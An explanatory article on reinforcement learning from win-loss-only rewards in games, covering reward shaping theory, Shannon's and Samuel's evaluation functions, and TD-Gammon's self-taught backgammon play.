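# Win-loss-only rewards in games, from TD-Gammon to AlphaZero

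## What a win-loss-only reward is, and the maxim it is said to support

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. With a win-loss-only reward, the program receives nothing until the game ends, and then a number that depends only on the result, for example +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Some of the strongest game-playing programs learned from such a reward: TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro wrote at IBM in the early 1990s for backgammon, and DeepMind's later programs AlphaGo Zero, for Go, and AlphaZero, for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. People often cite these programs as proof of the maxim that a designer should use the reward to specify what the program should achieve, not how it should do so.

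### The terms, in one short game

Suppose neither side in a chess game captures anything for eighteen moves. On move 19 White moves the queen next to Black's cornered king. Black's only legal reply is to take the queen with a rook, which then blocks the only square the king could have fled to. On move 20 White's knight gives checkmate.

With a win-loss-only reward, White receives 0 for each of the first nineteen moves and +1 for the last. The return, G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N, is the sum of the rewards still to come, and a learning program tries to maximize its expected return. Because every reward but the last is zero, the return is +1 from each of White's twenty positions and −1 from each of Black's.

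A policy is a rule for choosing moves that gives each legal move in each position a probability. The value of a position is the return a player can expect from it under a given policy. With a win-loss-only reward, this is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, so a position from which White wins 70 games in 100 and loses 30 has a value of 0.4. Reward and value can differ greatly. In the game, giving up the queen on move 19 earns a reward of zero, but the position just before it has a value of +1 for a player who knows the mate, and perhaps much less for a player whose policy is never to give up a queen.

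The program has to estimate these values from games. In self-play, it plays both sides and learns from the results. It then has to work out which moves deserve credit for a result, a problem researchers call credit assignment. Suppose White wins a game in which move 19 was decisive and move 6 may have been a blunder that Black failed to punish. The single +1 at the end does not show which of the twenty moves deserved it.

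### The maxim

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give the maxim in section 3.2 of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, where they write that the reward conveys to the learner "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved". They advise, for example, rewarding a chess program for winning and not for subgoals such as taking the opponent's pieces or controlling the centre of the board. Otherwise, the program may find a way to reach the subgoals without winning, for instance by taking pieces but losing the game.

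In a footnote, Sutton and Barto suggest that designers put what they know about chess into the program's starting policy or its initial estimates of value, rather than into the reward. They published the advice to reward only the result in their first edition in 1998 and kept it in the second, twenty years later. The practice is older than the advice. Donald Michie's matchbox machine for noughts and crosses, built in the early 1960s, learned from beads that he added or removed only after a game was over.

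### What happens when captures pay

Chess players have long given the pieces rough point values: 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook, and 9 for a queen. Many chess engines have used sums of these values to judge positions. Suppose a designer worries that a program will learn too slowly from results alone, and so adds a piece's value to the reward when the program takes it and subtracts the value when the program loses it.

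In the game above, White loses a queen and wins, for a total reward of −9 + 1 = −8. In a second game, White captures Black's queen, captures nothing else, and is checkmated, for a total of +9 − 1 = +8. The lost game scores sixteen points higher than the won one. A program that learned to maximise this reward perfectly would pass up checkmate to capture queens, and nothing in its training would count that as an error.

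If a program is also rewarded for capturing pieces, a larger reward for winning reduces its bias toward captures, but no finite reward removes it. One side's pieces are worth 39 points, or 103 if all eight pawns become queens before the opponent takes them, so a reward of 104 for a win and −104 for a loss ranks every won game above every lost one. But the program maximises its average reward over uncertain outcomes. Shifting one percentage point of probability from winning to losing lowers that average by 0.01 × 208 = 2.08 points, so the program would still accept that shift to capture a knight, which is worth 3.

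Some faults of this kind let an agent collect unlimited reward. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) show a row of positions leading to a goal worth 100, where each step has a reward of −1. If each step towards the goal earns an extra 3, a forward step earns 2 and a backward step still loses only 1. An agent then gains 1 each time it steps forward and back, and by repeating this forever it earns more than it would by reaching the goal. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm found the same fault in 1998 when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

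### Paying for changes in a potential

The bicycle suggests a repair: whatever the learner gains by moving towards the goal, it should give back when it moves away. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a theorem. The designer picks a function Φ, the potential, that gives each position s a number. For each move from s to the next position s′, the designer then adds to the ordinary reward

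F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the learner multiplies a reward for each step of delay. With γ = 1, which suits a game that is sure to end, delay does not reduce a reward, and the added term is the change in potential. In Klassen's row of positions, a forward step now earns −1 + 3 and a backward step −1 − 3. The round trip totals −2, the same as before the addition.

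Over a whole game the additions cancel. Written out for a game that passes through positions s₀, s₁, …, s_N with γ = 1, they are

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_{N−1})] = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If Φ is also zero at the start and at every possible end, the total reward for each game equals the reward for its result alone. Each policy's average reward is therefore unchanged, and so is the full ranking of policies.

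For chess, let Φ be the point value of White's pieces minus that of Black's. It is zero at the start because both sides have the same pieces. The designer has to set it to zero at the end, whatever is left on the board. When Black takes White's queen on move 19, Φ drops from 0 to −9 and White receives −9. When White gives checkmate, Φ rises from −9 to 0 and White receives +9, plus 1 for the win.

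| Reward | White gives up the queen and mates | White wins the queen and loses the game |
|---|---|---|
| Result only | +1 | −1 |
| Result plus points for captures | −9 + 1 = −8 | +9 − 1 = +8 |
| Result plus change in material count, with Φ = 0 at the end | −9 + 9 + 1 = +1 | +9 − 9 − 1 = −1 |

The last two rows differ only at the end of the game. Points for captures are already changes in the material count, but the faulty reward lacks the final term that cancels the accumulated points when the game ends.

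Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the potential must be zero wherever play stops. In his example, a learner can step into one of two end states, the first worth 0 with a potential of 1,000 and the second worth 100 with a potential of 10. With γ = 1, the shaped reward is 1,000 for the first and 110 for the second, so the learner would choose the worse ending. Grześ had earlier proposed adding no shaping reward on the final step, but he now shows that this does not help, because the distortion can arise one step earlier. In chess, for example, the mating move captures nothing, so the capture reward already adds nothing on the last move, and the −9 remains. A task with a single end state does not need the rule, because the leftover potential is the same for every game that reaches it. Chess does need it, because wins, losses and draws can each occur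 with many different balances of pieces on the board.

The 1999 theorem covers one learner in a fixed environment, but in self-play the opponent learns too. Grześ reports that later work extended the guarantee to several players, showing that the additions leave the set of Nash equilibria unchanged even when each player has a private potential. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. The condition on end states applies there as well. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, potential differences are the only additions guaranteed to preserve the best policy, apart from rescaling the whole reward.

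Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* gives a reason to think the theorem is compatible with the maxim, even though the designer is again rewarding material. Wiewiora proves that a learner with potential-based additions makes the same updates throughout training as a learner without them whose initial value estimates already contain the potential. Including a material count in the potential is therefore equivalent to starting with a guess that a player with an extra queen is likely to win, and Sutton and Barto's footnote would put such knowledge in the initial guess. The guess can be bad, as in the sacrifice game, where it lowers White's score by nine points one move before mate and the program has to learn to correct this. As Klassen notes, the ideal potential would be the true value of each position under best play, which is what the program is being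 trained to estimate.

### Stating the task and learning it

People who cite the game programs in support of the maxim usually make two claims. The first is that a win-loss-only reward specifies the task correctly, meaning that the policy that maximises it is the one the designer wanted. The second is that a program can learn from this reward in a practical amount of time. Neither claim implies the other. The capture reward arrives early and often but specifies the wrong task. A reward of +1 for proving a famous conjecture and 0 otherwise specifies its task well enough, but a program that starts from random symbols would never earn it.

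For chess, the first claim is close to true by definition. Tournaments score a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Doubling these scores and subtracting 1 gives +1, 0 and −1, and this rescaling does not change which policy is best. The reward depends only on the result, so a mate in two and a mate in sixty earn the same reward. According to *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (Schmidt, Moran and colleagues, 2020), AlphaZero-style programs often play moves that look slack to people once a win is secure, and they occasionally lose the advantage.

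Schmidt and colleagues tested this on a toy game with two kings on a narrow board, where a player wins by reaching the far side or capturing the other king, and a game that goes on too long is a draw. They trained programs with several rewards and matched each against a perfect player after every round of training. Programs with the plain +1, 0, −1 reward took a long time to stop making moves that kept a theoretical win but let the game time out. Even at the end of training, they did not hold out as long as possible in lost positions. Programs with a reward that shrank as the game went on reached optimal play quickly. The scoring favoured these programs because it counted speed, which the plain reward does not, so weak resistance in lost positions is not a failure under the plain reward. But the timeouts turned wins into draws, which the plain reward does penalise, and the programs were slow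 to learn from that penalty.

The usual objection to the second claim is that one number per game is very little to learn from. Later in the same textbook, Sutton and Barto warn that a learner may go for long stretches without receiving any reward. They also describe experiments in which a learner with limited time or computing power came closer to the designer's goal when it was rewarded for something other than that goal. These experiments are in tension with a strict reading of the maxim.

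But a single reward at the end of a game can still provide many training examples. When the twenty-move game ends, the program can pair the result with each of the 39 positions in which one side or the other had to move. These examples are far from independent, since they all carry the same result, and some of the moves behind it were bad. Over many games, though, the errors tend to average out, so a position that usually leads to wins acquires a high value even if a few of those wins were lucky.

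The program also doesn't have to wait for the end of each game to update its estimates. Once it has learned that the position after the queen's capture is won, it can raise its estimate for the position one move earlier, and then for the one before that. Temporal-difference learning works this way, adjusting each prediction towards the next. If the estimate falls from 0.4 to −0.2 after a move, the program immediately has evidence against that move, although the reward for it was zero. The learned values carry the effect of the final reward back to earlier moves.

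Self-play also helps, because the opponent is always about as strong as the learner. Leaving draws aside, the result of an even game carries one bit of information, the maximum for two outcomes. If one side wins 99 games in 100, the average falls to about 0.08 bits. A beginner who plays only grandmasters gets −1 whether it plays badly or very badly, but against another beginner its result depends on how well it plays.

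## Chess and checkers programs that count material

For decades the strongest chess programs judged positions largely by counting pieces. A programmer wrote an evaluation function that scored each position, and the program used the scores to compare the positions it could reach a few moves later. Because these programs received no reward for captures, they did not pass up checkmate to win a queen, as a program trained to maximise such a reward would.

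### Shannon's formula

The mathematician Claude Shannon published the basic design in 1950. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* starts from the evaluation function a perfect player would use: +1 if White can force a win, 0 if the position is a draw, and −1 if Black can force a win. A machine with this function could play perfectly by looking one move ahead. Nim, a game of taking matches from piles, has such a function, but nobody has a practical way to calculate one for chess. Shannon estimated that there are 10¹²⁰ variations to play out from the starting position, so a machine checking one per microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

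He therefore proposed an approximation:

f = 200K + 9Q + 5R + 3(B + N) + P − 0.5(D + S + I) + 0.1M + …

Each letter stands for White's count minus Black's. K, Q, R, B, N and P are for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D is for doubled pawns, which share a file with another pawn of their own side. S is for backward pawns, which have fallen behind their neighbours and cannot safely advance. I is for isolated pawns, which have no friendly pawn on a neighbouring file. M is for mobility, the number of legal moves. Shannon called the weights 0.5 and 0.1 rough estimates, and the dots stand for terms he left out.

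Take a position in which White has a king on g1, a rook on d1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a rook on b7, a knight on a5 and pawns on a7, f7, g7 and h7. Neither side can capture anything. Counting each side's moves as if it were that side's turn, the formula gives:

| Term | White | Black | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooks | 1 | 1 | 5 × 0 = 0 |
| Knights | 0 | 1 | 3 × (−1) = −3 |
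| Pawns | 3 | 4 | 1 × (−1) = −1 |
| Isolated pawns | 0 | 1 | −0.5 × (−1) = +0.5 |
| Legal moves | 20 | 22 | 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2 |
| Total | | | −3.7 |

By this measure Black is ahead by nearly four pawns. But if it is White's turn, White can checkmate by moving the rook to d8. Black's own pawns block the king's escape, and no black piece can take the rook or block the check.

### Searching before scoring

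The program finds the mate by search. It generates its own legal moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies and so on, and applies the formula only to the positions where it stops. It then works backwards using minimax, which assumes White will choose the highest available score and Black the lowest. In a small example of Shannon's, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The lowest scores Black can reach after each of White's moves are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move.

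Later programmers added a shortcut, alpha-beta search, which gives the same answer with less work. Suppose the program has established that the first move it considers for White secures at least +1. If the first reply it examines to the second move scores −7, it can abandon the second move, because Black can already hold White to −7 or worse. The saving depends on examining good moves early. With 30 legal moves at every turn, a full search of three moves by each side ends in 30⁶, or 729 million, positions. With the best possible ordering, alpha-beta search scores only about 54,000 of them.

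The program also has to stop searching at a suitable position. If White has just taken a queen and Black is about to recapture, a material count would show White a queen ahead, which is meaningless. Shannon's rule was to score only quiet positions. Later engines implement this rule with a quiescence search, which plays out the remaining captures before applying the evaluation function.

Shannon's formula accounts for checkmate through the value of the king. He chose 200 because it exceeds everything else in the formula combined, and noted that any other sufficiently large number would work. In the position above, a search that continues to the capture of Black's king scores the rook move at about +196, so the program plays it even though White is a knight and a pawn behind.

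### From ten quantities to thousands

Shannon's formula is a weighted sum, and later programmers kept that form. In the usual notation,

v(s) = φ(s) · w = φ₁(s)w₁ + φ₂(s)w₂ + … + φₙ(s)wₙ,

where φ(s) is a list of numbers describing the position s, its features, and w is the list of their weights. Shannon's printed formula has ten kinds of feature. In an appendix he suggested others, including passed pawns, rooks on open files, advanced knights, pins and attacks on the squares around the king.

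IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its builders Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu wrote in 2002 that its chess chips recognised roughly 8,000 patterns, each with its own value. Some were as simple as a particular piece on a particular square. The builders set most of the values by hand. The machine's 480 chips searched well over a hundred million positions a second.

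Stockfish 8, the open-source engine that DeepMind chose as AlphaZero's opponent, had a similar design. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) lists the features it used to evaluate positions. Pieces had different point values in the middlegame and the endgame, with corrections for certain combinations of material and for the square each piece stood on. The evaluation also included mobility, trapped pieces, pawn structure, king safety, the bishop pair and outposts, which are advanced squares where a piece is hard to drive away. The developers set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. They have since replaced this evaluation with a neural network.

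People's knowledge of chess also shaped Stockfish's search. Null-move pruning relies on the assumption that passing is worse than the best real move, so if a side would still stand well after passing, the program can usually cut the line short. Futility pruning skips moves that could not raise the score enough to matter. The program searched checks more deeply and unpromising moves less deeply, and it examined captures in an order based on the values of the pieces involved. It took its opening moves from a prepared book, and for positions with six or sometimes seven pieces it could look up the perfect move in a table.

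### Why the count is not a reward

A reward for captures discourages a queen sacrifice that wins a twenty-move game. A Shannon-type program can find the sacrifice if it searches far enough to reach the mate. It scores only the position at the end of each line, so it gives no penalty when Black takes the queen, and the mate outweighs the missing queen. Shannon wrote that such a machine "will readily sacrifice a queen" if the combination ends within its computing limits.

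No finite bonus for winning fixes the problem with rewarding captures, because the learner maximises its average reward. Minimax instead picks the highest or lowest score at each turn, so only the order of the scores matters. If every checkmate scores higher than any amount of material, the program will choose a forced mate it has found over any capture.

Chess and checkers programs use the material count when the search stops before the game ends. The count replaces the final result of +1, 0 or −1, which nobody can calculate from that position. Shannon argued from experience that, other things being equal, the side with more material usually has the better game, and that a lead of a queen is much easier to convert into a win than a lead of a pawn. In reinforcement learning terms, the count is an estimate of value, used like a prediction of the result but measured in pawns.

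Programs can also learn piece values from the results of games. Shannon suggested that a second program might vary the weights and keep those that won the highest percentage of games. Silver and colleagues report that Donald Beal and Martin Smith later estimated piece values for chess and shogi by temporal-difference learning, starting from random values and using only self-play. They also describe Meep, a chess program with handcrafted features that learned its weights through self-play, again starting from random values. After this training, Meep beat international masters in 13 of 15 games.

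AlphaZero and Stockfish 8 therefore had the same goal. AlphaZero estimated value with a neural network trained on the results of its own games, while Stockfish used features and weights that people had chosen and tuned. The two programs also searched differently. AlphaZero's victory in their 2017 match is evidence about these combined methods of estimation and search. It cannot show that a win-loss-only reward is better than a reward for material, because neither program was rewarded for material.

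### Where the estimate misleads

Counting material sometimes gives a plainly wrong evaluation. A king and two knights cannot force mate against a bare king, yet Shannon's material terms put the side with the knights six points ahead. Shannon expected such cases and wrote that one could probably find a counterexample to any chess principle. A programmer can handle exceptions with special rules or a table of solved endings, but only after someone has identified them.

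Long-term sacrifices are harder to account for. A player may give up a knight to confine the opponent's pieces and win thirty moves later. If the search ends after ten moves, the program has to judge the sacrifice by the position it has reached. In Shannon's formula a knight is worth 3 and an extra legal move 0.1, so White would need 30 more legal moves than Black to offset the knight through mobility alone. That is about the total number of moves a player has in a typical position. Stockfish's terms for trapped pieces and king safety raise the score of such a sacrifice, but only as far as its programmers foresaw what would make it work. Rules for shortening the search may also cut off a line that looks bad on material before the program reaches the compensation.

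A program can also postpone a loss until it falls outside the search. The computer-chess researcher Hans Berliner named this fault the horizon effect in the 1970s. Suppose White's bishop has no escape. Black needs one move to attack it and another to take it, and the program searches two moves ahead for each side. Most lines end with the bishop gone and a score of −3. But White can first attack Black's queen with a pawn, and Black has to use a move to take the pawn. The search now ends just after Black attacks the bishop. The program scores this line at −1 and chooses it, although White will still lose the bishop, for a total of −4. The quiescence search does not help, because it is White's turn and White has nothing to capture.

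### Samuel's checkers program

In a conventional engine, errors like these stay the same until a programmer changes the weights. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, built a checkers program that adjusted its own weights using its own scores. He completed the first learning version in 1955, demonstrated it on television the next year, and described the work in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959).

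Samuel's checkers program chose its moves using Shannon's design. It searched at least three half-moves ahead, continued while captures were pending, and scored the final positions with a weighted sum. In checkers a player who cannot move loses, and the program tested for this separately. The next most important quantity was the piece advantage, with kings and ordinary men weighted three to two. Samuel fixed this term so that the program could not alter it, and described it as one of the instructions "defining its task". He noted that with the sign reversed, the program would have learned to play better and better give-away checkers.

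Samuel tried two methods of learning. In the first, the program stored positions with the scores that its search had returned. When a later search reached a stored position, it could use the old score and so in effect look further ahead. In won endings, such as two kings against one, every move led to a position with a winning score, so the program did not favour moves that brought the win closer. Samuel remedied this by shrinking a score slightly for each half-move between the current position and the one it came from, which made a near win worth more than a distant one. Schmidt and colleagues tried much the same remedy sixty years later with their shrinking reward. With about 53,000 stored positions, Samuel's program played good openings and recognised most won and lost endings, but he rated it only a better-than-average novice.

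In the second method the program adjusted the weights. Besides the fixed piece advantage, it used 16 terms from a list of 38 and regularly replaced those that seemed useless. At each turn it subtracted the score saved at its previous turn from the score that a search now returned, and Samuel called the difference delta. If the earlier score was +2 and the new one +5, delta was +3 and the earlier score had probably been too low. The program then gave more weight to terms that had counted in its favour and less to those that had counted against it. A negative delta had the opposite effect.

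This is an early form of temporal-difference learning, since the program moved each prediction towards a later one. But the method did not tie the last prediction to the actual result, and winning earned no reward. Results affected the weights only indirectly, when two copies of the program played each other. One copy, Alpha, changed its weights during the game, while the other, Beta, kept its own fixed. If Alpha won, or was ahead when the game was cut short, Beta copied Alpha's weights. If Beta came out ahead, Alpha received a black mark, and after about three of these the program set Alpha's largest adjustable weight to zero.

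Samuel reported two series of games between the copies. In the first, which lasted 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12. Its play rose from extremely poor to what observers called better than average, but the learning was erratic, and at least 20 different terms held the largest weight at some point. Samuel then made the program replace terms less often and respond more cautiously to an opponent's mistakes. In the first 28 games of the second series, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. He warned that the two results were not strictly comparable, partly because Beta copied Alpha less often in the second series. He also warned that there were too few games to show that the learning was stable.

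Piece advantage was a reasonable guide for this learner, because nearly all games of checkers end with the capture of the loser's last piece. It was less useful in the ending with two kings against one, because the lead stays the same until the final capture and so doesn't show whether the stronger side is making progress. After 28 games, the program that adjusted its weights still could not win this ending when the lone king was in a double corner, the safest place on the board.

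Samuel pointed out a deeper problem in a footnote. A program that only makes its earlier scores agree with its later ones could succeed by scoring something irrelevant that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. Delta, the difference between the earlier and later scores, would always be zero, so the program would have nothing to correct. He believed that the fixed piece-advantage term prevented this.

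In section 16.2 of their textbook, Sutton and Barto say that the fixed term makes such useless solutions less likely but does not rule them out. If an adjustable term tends to rise and fall with the piece advantage, a negative weight on it can cancel the fixed term and leave nearly the same score for every position. The program could therefore get worse with experience, and they note that Samuel reported this during long runs of self-play. Samuel thought that setting the largest weight to zero moved the program off a minor peak, where any small change made its play worse. Sutton and Barto suggest that doing so may instead have broken up a set of weights that were consistent with one another but had little to do with winning. Scoring the final position of each game as +1 for a win or −1 for a loss would have exposed such weights, because no constant score can match both.

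## TD-Gammon and backgammon

In TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro used temporal-difference learning to train a neural network to predict how a game of backgammon would end. He corrected the network's last prediction against the actual result, which Samuel's checkers program had not done.

In backgammon, two players race 15 checkers each in opposite directions along a track of 24 points, moving by the roll of two dice. A checker alone on a point is a blot, and an opponent who lands on it hits it and sends it back to the start. A player with two or more checkers on a point holds it, and the opponent cannot land there. The first player to take all their checkers off the board wins. If the loser has not taken any off, the win is a gammon and counts double. Players can also offer to double the stakes during the game.

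The dice make deep search impractical in backgammon. There are 21 different rolls and about 20 legal ways to play each, so every half-move of look-ahead multiplies the number of positions by about 400, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. A program therefore has to judge positions well without looking far ahead. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) explains that programmers had tried to copy this judgement from experts, but their programs remained far weaker than the best players.

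### How the network learned

The network's input was a list of 198 numbers. *Applications and Case Studies*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, describes the encoding. Each of the 24 points has four numbers for White and four for Black. The first is 1 if there is a single checker on the point, the second is 1 if there are two or more, and the third is 1 if there are exactly three. If there are more than three, the fourth is (n − 3)/2, where n is the number of checkers. The last six numbers record the checkers waiting to re-enter after a hit, the checkers already taken off, and whose turn it is. Even this "raw" input distinguishes blots (single checkers) from held points (two or more), which matters in backgammon, but it does not indicate which is better.

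Every input feeds into each of 40 hidden units. A hidden unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products, and passes the sum x through σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which is always between 0 and 1. The output units do the same with the hidden units' values. The network has about 8,000 weights, which Tesauro initially set to small random values.

The network chose the moves for both sides. After each roll, the program tried every legal play, had the network score the resulting positions, and made the play with the best score for the side to move. At first the moves were effectively random, and a game could last for thousands of half-moves, compared with the usual 50 or 60 in games between people.

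After each half-move, the program adjusted its weights w by a rule that Richard Sutton had devised, called TD(λ), with the Greek letter lambda:

w_{t+1} − w_t = α (Y_{t+1} − Y_t) [λ^{t−1}∇Y₁ + … + λ∇Y_{t−1} + ∇Y_t].

Here Y_t is the prediction for the position at step t. The difference Y_{t+1} − Y_t is the error, which is positive if the program rates the new position higher than the previous one. The gradient ∇Y_k measures how the prediction for position k changes with each weight, so a small step along it raises that prediction. The learning rate α keeps each adjustment small. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly an error corrects earlier predictions. The latest prediction receives the full correction, the one before it λ times as much, the one before that λ² times as much, and so on. After the last position there is no next prediction, so the program uses the result z instead.

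In this example, a game has only four positions, and the network has one output, White's chance of winning. White wins, so z = 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the program stores each prediction separately, so correcting one doesn't change the others. The last three columns give the total correction to each prediction before multiplying by α.

| Position | Prediction | Error | λ = 0 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 |
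|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.21 | +0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 | −0.20 | +0.16 | +0.40 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.70 − 0.40 = +0.30 | +0.30 | +0.51 | +0.60 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 1 − 0.70 = +0.30 | +0.30 | +0.30 | +0.30 |

The second position shows the effect of λ. White's chances seemed to fall just after it, so with λ = 0 the program lowers its prediction. With λ = 0.7, the two later errors also count, and the total is −0.20 + 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.49 × 0.30 = +0.157. If α is 0.1, the prediction rises from 0.60 to about 0.616. With λ = 1, the predictions in between cancel, as the potentials did in reward shaping, and the total is the result minus the prediction, 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. Tesauro used λ = 0.7 and α = 0.1 in his early experiments. In a real network, all positions share the same weights, so correcting one prediction also changes the predictions for similar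 positions, which is how the network could evaluate positions that had not come up in training.

TD-Gammon represented a game's result with four components: White wins a plain game, White wins a gammon, Black wins a plain game, and Black wins a gammon. If p₁ to p₄ are the predicted probabilities in that order, White's expected score is p₁ + 2p₂ − p₃ − 2p₄. Suppose a cautious play wins 60% of games and loses 40%, all plain. Its expected score is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. A bold play with 40% plain wins, 16% gammon wins, and 44% plain losses has an expected score of 0.40 + 0.32 − 0.44 = 0.28. The bold play wins less often but earns more points on average, so training with a reward of +1 or −1 would have favored the wrong play. Tesauro left out the rare triple-value win and did not include doubling in the training. He later added a formula from the 1970s that used the network's estimates to make doubling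 decisions.

### Expert moves and expert features

Tesauro had already written a strong backgammon program, Neurogammon, which won the 1989 Computer Olympiad. It too was a neural network, but he had trained it on recorded expert games. Its input included the raw board and handcrafted features for ideas that experts use, such as the strength of a blockade and the probability that the opponent will hit a blot.

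Tesauro's best self-taught network using only raw input had 40 hidden units and trained for 200,000 games (the textbook chapter gives 300,000). It played about as well as Neurogammon. He then added Neurogammon's features to the input and again trained by self-play. The result, TD-Gammon 1.0, was far stronger than Neurogammon or any other earlier program. In *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play*, Tesauro (1994) described the raw-input network as a strong intermediate player and credited the features with "a truly staggering level of performance".

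Tesauro's early tests against Gammontool, a Sun Microsystems program, make it possible to roughly separate the effects of the two kinds of help. He estimated that a decent intermediate player would win about 60% of games against it and an expert about 75%.

| Input | Trained on expert moves | Trained on self-play results |
|---|---|---|
| Raw board | 59% | 66% |
| Raw board and handcrafted features | 65% (Neurogammon) | 71%, and still improving |

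Learning from results instead of from experts added six or seven percentage points in both rows, and the features added five or six in both columns. The top row gives the closest comparison because its two networks were identical. There, the self-taught network also won 55% of 10,000 games against the expert-trained one, but it had far more to learn from, since the expert had labelled only about 15,000 positions. Tesauro also noticed that the network trained on expert moves copied a blocking style that led to complicated positions it could not handle. The self-taught network mostly met positions that its own style produced, and learned to play those.

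Giving a program a feature as an input is different from rewarding it for that feature. When Samuel fixed the weight on piece advantage, his program had to treat extra pieces as good. A network that receives the probability of being hit as an input can learn to give it a large weight, a small one or none, depending on the results of its games. TD-Gammon therefore followed the maxim while still relying on expert knowledge, which Tesauro had removed from the training signal but kept in the description of the board.

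### Matches against leading players

TD-Gammon played several series of games against some of the world's best players. *Applications and Case Studies* gives the number of training games and the results of version 3.0.

| Version | Training games | Search | Opponents | Points | Per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 300,000 | Own move | Robertie, Magriel, Davis | −13 in 51 games | −0.25 |
| 2.0 | 800,000 | Up to the opponent's reply | Various grandmasters | −7 in 38 games | −0.18 |
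| 2.1 | 1,500,000 | Up to the opponent's reply | Robertie | −1 in 40 games | −0.03 |
| 3.0 | 1,500,000 | One half-move further | Kazaros | +6 in 20 games | +0.30 |

These samples are small for a game with dice. If two equal players staked one point on each of 40 games, one would typically finish about six points ahead, and gammons and doubling make the swings larger. The 40 games with Bill Robertie, a former world champion, are therefore too few to distinguish a program equal to him from one that loses 0.2 points a game.

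Robertie's judgement of the moves is better evidence. He estimated that version 1.0 would lose 0.2 to 0.25 points a game against world-class players, and that version 2.1 was within a few hundredths of a point of the best. The strongest earlier commercial program would lose 0.66, and most commercial programs well over one point. He estimated that BKG, which Hans Berliner had built in the 1970s with a handcrafted evaluation, would lose 0.3 to 0.4. BKG had beaten the world champion Luigi Villa in a seven-point match, and *Backgammon Articles*, an online collection, describes it as the first program to beat a world champion at any board or card game. By Robertie's estimates, though, BKG was clearly weaker than a champion and only modestly weaker than TD-Gammon 1.0.

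Analysts can reduce the effect of luck with a rollout, in which a computer plays out each candidate move thousands of times with different dice rolls and compares the average results. Kit Woolsey, one of the top-ranked players of the time, checked dozens of TD-Gammon's games this way. He concluded that it judged complex positions better than he did but made technical errors in simpler ones that a person could calculate. In a later rollout analysis, Tesauro found that version 3.1 was much better than top players at moving checkers and slightly better at doubling.

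TD-Gammon also changed how experts open the game. For 30 years, nearly all of them had played a first roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by using the 1 to move a checker from their 6 point to their 5 point. This play, called slotting, risks a hit for the chance to make a strong point next turn. TD-Gammon rated splitting the two rearmost checkers higher, with one moving from the 24 point to the 23 point. After Robertie published TD-Gammon's rollouts in 1992, a few leading players tried the split and did well in tournaments. By 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from tournament play.

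### Why backgammon suited the method

Boyan (1992) independently confirmed Tesauro's findings in a master's thesis. According to the abstract of Tesauro's *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002), at least two other self-taught programs also appeared to play better than any human. Repeating the success in other games proved much harder, which suggests that it depended partly on backgammon itself.

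Tesauro gives several reasons why self-play worked in backgammon. The dice take the program into a wide range of positions. In a game without chance, two copies of a program can keep playing the same narrow set of games and settle on a terrible strategy that works against a copy of itself. The dice also help to ensure that games end, as does the rule that checkers move only forwards except when hit. Even random play therefore eventually produces a winner and a reward. In chess, random players could move their pieces back and forth indefinitely if no rule stopped them.

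The value function is also smoother in backgammon than in chess. A small change in a backgammon position usually produces a small change in the chance of winning, so a network can learn the function fairly easily. A chess position is won, drawn or lost under perfect play, and moving one pawn by one square may change the result.

The network could also learn simple ideas before their exceptions. In the first few thousand games it learned roughly that blots are bad and held points are good. A weighted sum of the raw inputs can express both ideas, and they were enough to play better than a typical human beginner. Later it learned exceptions, such as that holding the 7 point helps early in the game but becomes a liability once a player has brought all their other checkers home.

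TD-Gammon could choose good moves even when its predictions were inaccurate. Its estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, while the difference between a good play and a poor one is often much smaller. But the positions a player can reach with a given roll are nearly alike, so the network's errors tended to be about the same for all of them, and their ranking stayed correct.

The delay between moves and the final reward seems to have been less of an obstacle than one might expect. Tesauro found that the raw network played the early stages well and the final race badly, although the race is closest to the reward. He attributed the poor race play more to the network's input and design than to the distance from the result. He also roughly estimated how many games training would need. Each result carries one bit of information, or two with gammons, and a network with several thousand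 weights might need four to eight bits per weight. That implies tens of thousands of games, which a computer could play in days or weeks.

### Learning without credit assignment

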